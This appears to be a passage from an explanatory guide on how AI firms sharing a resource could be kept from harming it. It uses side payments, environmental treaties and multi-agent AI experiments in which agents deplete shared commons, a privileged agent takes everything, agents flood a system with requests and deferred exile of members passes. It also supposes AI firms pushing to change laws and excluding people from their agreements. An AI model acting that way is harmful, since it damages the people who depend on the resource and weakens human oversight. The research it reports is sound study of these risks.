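A payment of 4 after checking works even with completely impatient firms, because it covers the whole cost of restraint. More patient firms need less, about 2.76 a round with a δ of 0.35 and about 1.14 with a δ of 0.95. Patience could save people more than half the cost, unless the firms use it to bargain for a better price (see Step 6).

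For this solution to work, people need enough wealth to pay 20 a round for as long as the firms could do harm, and that wealth has to be safe from the firms (see Step 8). They also need reliable emissions readings, or they will end up paying firms that cheat.

The firms also have to believe that people will keep paying. If people pay only after checking that the firms have held back, they could save 20 by refusing to pay. But if the restraint is worth 500 a round to them, they would then lose 480 in every later round. A single payer would keep paying as long as its δ is at least 0.04.

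There may be millions of payers, each of whom would like the others to pay. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization studied this problem for rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve wildlife. In its model, fewer countries can keep up full payments as the gains from cooperation rise. With the benefits held fixed and the cost of conservation varied, 23 countries can cooperate fully when there is almost nothing to gain, but only three can when the gains are large. A government could solve this problem within one country by taxing everyone, but not between countries.

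Payments can also encourage the harm they are supposed to prevent. If firms profit from restraining themselves, an eleventh firm might set up a dirty factory just to get paid for not running it. Similarly, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that chemical plants in Russia began producing more of certain waste gases once they could sell carbon credits for destroying them. People could avoid this by paying only the existing firms, but then they would need some other way to stop new ones.

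### What environmental treaties suggest

Countries face a problem much like that of the ten firms, since no world government can force them to keep their agreements. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that countries would have their own reasons to join and obey. He concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

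FAO, which sets out the theory in detail, finds that in one model grim trigger would sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, as long as they don't discount the future by more than 100% a year, so impatience doesn't explain why cooperation fails. But the threat doesn't survive renegotiation (see Step 6). In a large group, each country causes only a small share of the damage, and the others won't carry out a large punishment over a small breach.

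In the study, if countries can use only punishments they would actually carry out, full cooperation breaks down above a certain number of countries, even if they hardly discount the future. In one set of examples, the limit is 67 countries. It rises to 102 only when the gains from cooperation fall by more than half, so large treaties tend to be possible when they don't achieve much.

AI agents might do better than this if they could bind themselves. Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad showed in 2016 that countries can sometimes form large, long-lasting treaties if they can commit to them for a chosen number of years. The countries in Barrett's repeated game can punish each other only by cutting pollution less, but firms that had paid deposits in advance could pay fines instead (see Steps 3 and 4). This is a good reason to think commitment could help AI agents protect a shared resource, but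 only if they would all gain from protecting it.

The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 combined most of the devices in this guide. Canada and Japan were killing seals at sea, which was wasteful and had helped bring the seals close to extinction. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the treaty banned hunting at sea and required Russia and the United States to give Canada and Japan part of their catch as compensation. Officials could search ships they suspected of breaking the ban. If a country broke it and the others couldn't agree on a remedy, any of them could end the whole treaty, much like grim trigger. The treaty worked, but it had only four parties, and they protected the seals because they wanted the fur.

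The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is harder to explain because it involves so many countries. It bans trade in the restricted substances with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses access to the market. It also has a fund to help poorer countries with their costs. In November 2026, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat announced $695 million for the fund over the next three years. The Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

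But some countries had little reason to cheat. FAO cites a 1988 US government estimate that put the country's cost of compliance at $21 billion and its benefit at $3,575 billion. Even if the US had acted alone, the benefit would have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, so the US was like a firm that gets back more than its restraint costs.

Most of that estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths. An AI that did the same calculation for its machines would have left those deaths out and might have decided that the treaty wasn't worth having.

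Climate change is closer to the ten-producer problem, because most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes to other countries. According to the latest UN emissions report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. To limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after a temporary overshoot, countries would have to cut this total by 45% by 2035. Keeping all their current pledges would cut it by only 11–15%. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century.

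The UN report is more encouraging about technology. Solar and wind power have consistently grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the extract in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In the ten-producer example with b = 0.3, lowering the cost of restraint from 4 to 2 has the same effect on the firms as a payment of 2 after checking. If the cost fell below 0.3, each firm would restrain itself without any agreement. AI that made clean production cheap could therefore do more for the planet than AI that was good at keeping agreements.

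Even the ozone treaty has trouble with monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere persistently differs from the amount countries report. At the meeting that renewed the fund, countries failed to agree on how to set up more monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

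The size of the ozone hole is a poor substitute because it varies so much. The same article describes an Antarctic ozone hole that was among the smallest in decades. According to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the 2026 hole reached its greatest extent two days after that article appeared, though long-term recovery remains on track. Someone looking only at the hole's size would find it very hard to tell whether a country had cheated that year.

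### AI agents that share a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents can look after a shared resource. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of the same model catch fish from one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore catch 10 tonnes each per month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. In other versions, the agents graze sheep on a shared pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

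Most models destroyed the resource within the first month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53% of runs. When the researchers added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit, this fell to 33%. The agents did better when they could talk or were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests the same explanation.

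These models are now old, and newer ones do better in some similar games. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model draw money from a pool that doubles each round. Five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. But this game is easier than GovSim because the agents also share the value of whatever they leave in the pool. An agent that takes $3 more gains 1 point but loses 0.75 of a point from its share.

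Borah then made one agent a "king" that moved last, saw what the others had taken, and could take everything that was left. Only GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every run. GPT-5, which had never failed with equal agents, failed in every run, and its pool lasted less than four rounds on average. The firms in the ten-producer example are assumed to be equal, so the example may be too optimistic for a world where one AI firm is far more powerful than the rest.

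Another experiment suggests that AI agents can be too impatient even when the resource is entirely for their own use. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest at a medium level. The agents could store energy privately or reduce their own demand, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

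The researchers tested small models from the GPT and Gemini families, along with Grok 4.3. All three preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20% higher than the maximum refill rate, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and the reserve fell below its best level within five to seven rounds. This left the agents with less electricity for themselves later.

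Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents with a δ of 0.95 would have preserved the reserve. The models behaved more like agents with a lower δ. They may have cared less about the future or just failed to predict what the others would do, but either problem would hurt the ten firms.

Anthropic found a more extreme failure in an experiment with a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. All the agents would have gained from making fewer requests, so their interests were not the main obstacle. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might help them agree on rules, but adds that this would depend on their instructions, their motivations and the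 model's willingness to collaborate.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested whether agents could write rules for themselves. Five agents shared a lake like GovSim's, and each needed seven units of fish a round to survive. They could write laws as short programs, preview each law's effects, and vote on it.

When fish were plentiful, laws raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, though this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, laws raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed laws to exile a member but nearly always voted them down.

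The agents' votes depended on how the law presented the exile. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in some future crisis. Showing the agents the law's full code didn't close this gap. A group of AI firms might similarly reject a plan to cut off a town's water but accept a rule that would cut it off in the next drought.

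Spare resources made exile almost unnecessary. When Rehm gave the agents a shared reserve of 100 units at the start, 11 of the 40 groups lasted without starvation, and 10 of those kept all five members. If AI firms control things that people need, people may be safest when there is enough for everyone.

### Harm that can't be undone

All the agreements so far deter cheating with the threat of a later punishment or the loss of a later payment. These threats can also deter permanent damage, because a firm that receives 2 a round for protecting a river loses those payments if it ruins the river, whether or not the river can recover. But if the river can't recover, the threat has to work every time.

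Accidents make this much more likely. Suppose each of the ten firms accidentally fails to restrain itself in 1% of rounds, and any one failure causes permanent damage. Then the damage will happen after about ten rounds on average. To make the resource last 1,000 rounds on average, each firm would have to reduce its failure rate to about one in 10,000. Patience and well-designed punishments don't prevent this kind of mistake. Some harms also take years to appear (see Step 3), so the damage may be permanent before anyone knows about it.

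If climate damage would hurt the firms too, the danger can help them cooperate. A firm that knows it will push the climate past a dangerous threshold has a strong reason to stop, because no later agreement between the firms could cancel the damage.

However, this works much better if everyone knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 by having people contribute to a shared pot to avoid a catastrophe. People usually cooperated when they knew how much the pot needed, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a similar game that Barrett ran before the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Players stated a common goal and pledged their own contributions, as countries do under the agreement, again without knowing the exact threshold.

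Real thresholds are uncertain in this way. According to the UN emissions report, each fraction of a degree above 1.5°C, and each additional year spent there, raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, ocean currents, coral and the carbon in frozen soil. AI could help locate these thresholds more precisely. But if a threshold matters only to people, the firms have no reason to stay below it, even if they know exactly where it is.

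### Other ways to make human needs count

**Building agents that care about people** could be very effective. Suppose b is 0.3, and each firm's restraint is worth 50 to the people nearby. If every AI gave people's benefits 1% of the weight it gives its own firm's profit, b would in effect rise to 0.8. The ten firms would then want an agreement, and a δ of about 0.44 would be enough to sustain it. With a weight of about 7.4% or more, each firm would restrain itself whatever the others did.

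Those values are hard to keep in place. A firm that is the only one to restrain itself loses 3.7 a round, so rivals that care less could outcompete it or persuade its owners to change its AI. The AI's values might also drift as new models replace old ones (see Step 2).

**Lawmakers can set legal limits on what firms do.** A firm saves 3.7 each time it breaks the limit, so a fine of more than 3.7 deters it if inspectors always catch it. If they catch it one time in ten, the fine has to be more than 37. The law can work even if the firms don't gain from it, and people don't have to pay them to comply. Lawmakers can also base the limit on what people need to stay healthy, rather than on what the firms would agree to.

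Legal limits work only if a government can enforce them on very capable firms, which may prefer to get the law changed (see Step 7). Firms could also move to another country. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's might discourage this, as long as the firms still wanted to sell to countries with strict laws.

A fine comes too late to prevent permanent damage, so the law would have to require firms to prove that a process is safe before they use it, or to test it first on a small scale.

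**Giving people a veto over agreements between AIs** can't protect the planet on its own. If the firms haven't agreed to restrain themselves, people have nothing to veto and the harm continues. A veto can stop AIs from agreeing to exclude people, but only if people know about the agreement. If firms just copy each other's behaviour, people may not know.

A veto could be more useful as a bargaining tool. Suppose each firm would gain 2 a round from a different agreement, such as one to share a power grid. People could refuse to approve it unless the firms also restrained their harm. Each firm would then get 2 − 1 = 1 a round, the same as when people paid it 2, but people would pay nothing. The agreement would hold if δ were at least 0.79, assuming a firm that cheated would keep access to the grid until the next round.

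Vetoes also slow decisions down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists keeping humans in the loop and limiting AIs' power to commit as possible ways to reduce the dangers of commitment. But it predicts that AI systems that act on their own will have a competitive advantage over those that wait for people. Waiting is less of a problem for a few major agreements than for everyday decisions, and it is well worth it when the alternative might be permanent damage.

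The people with the veto would also need to understand what they were approving. In Rehm's experiment, voters were much more willing to accept an exile if it would happen later, even when they could read the whole law. A useful review would therefore have to test how each agreement would treat people during a drought or power shortage, as well as on the day it took effect.
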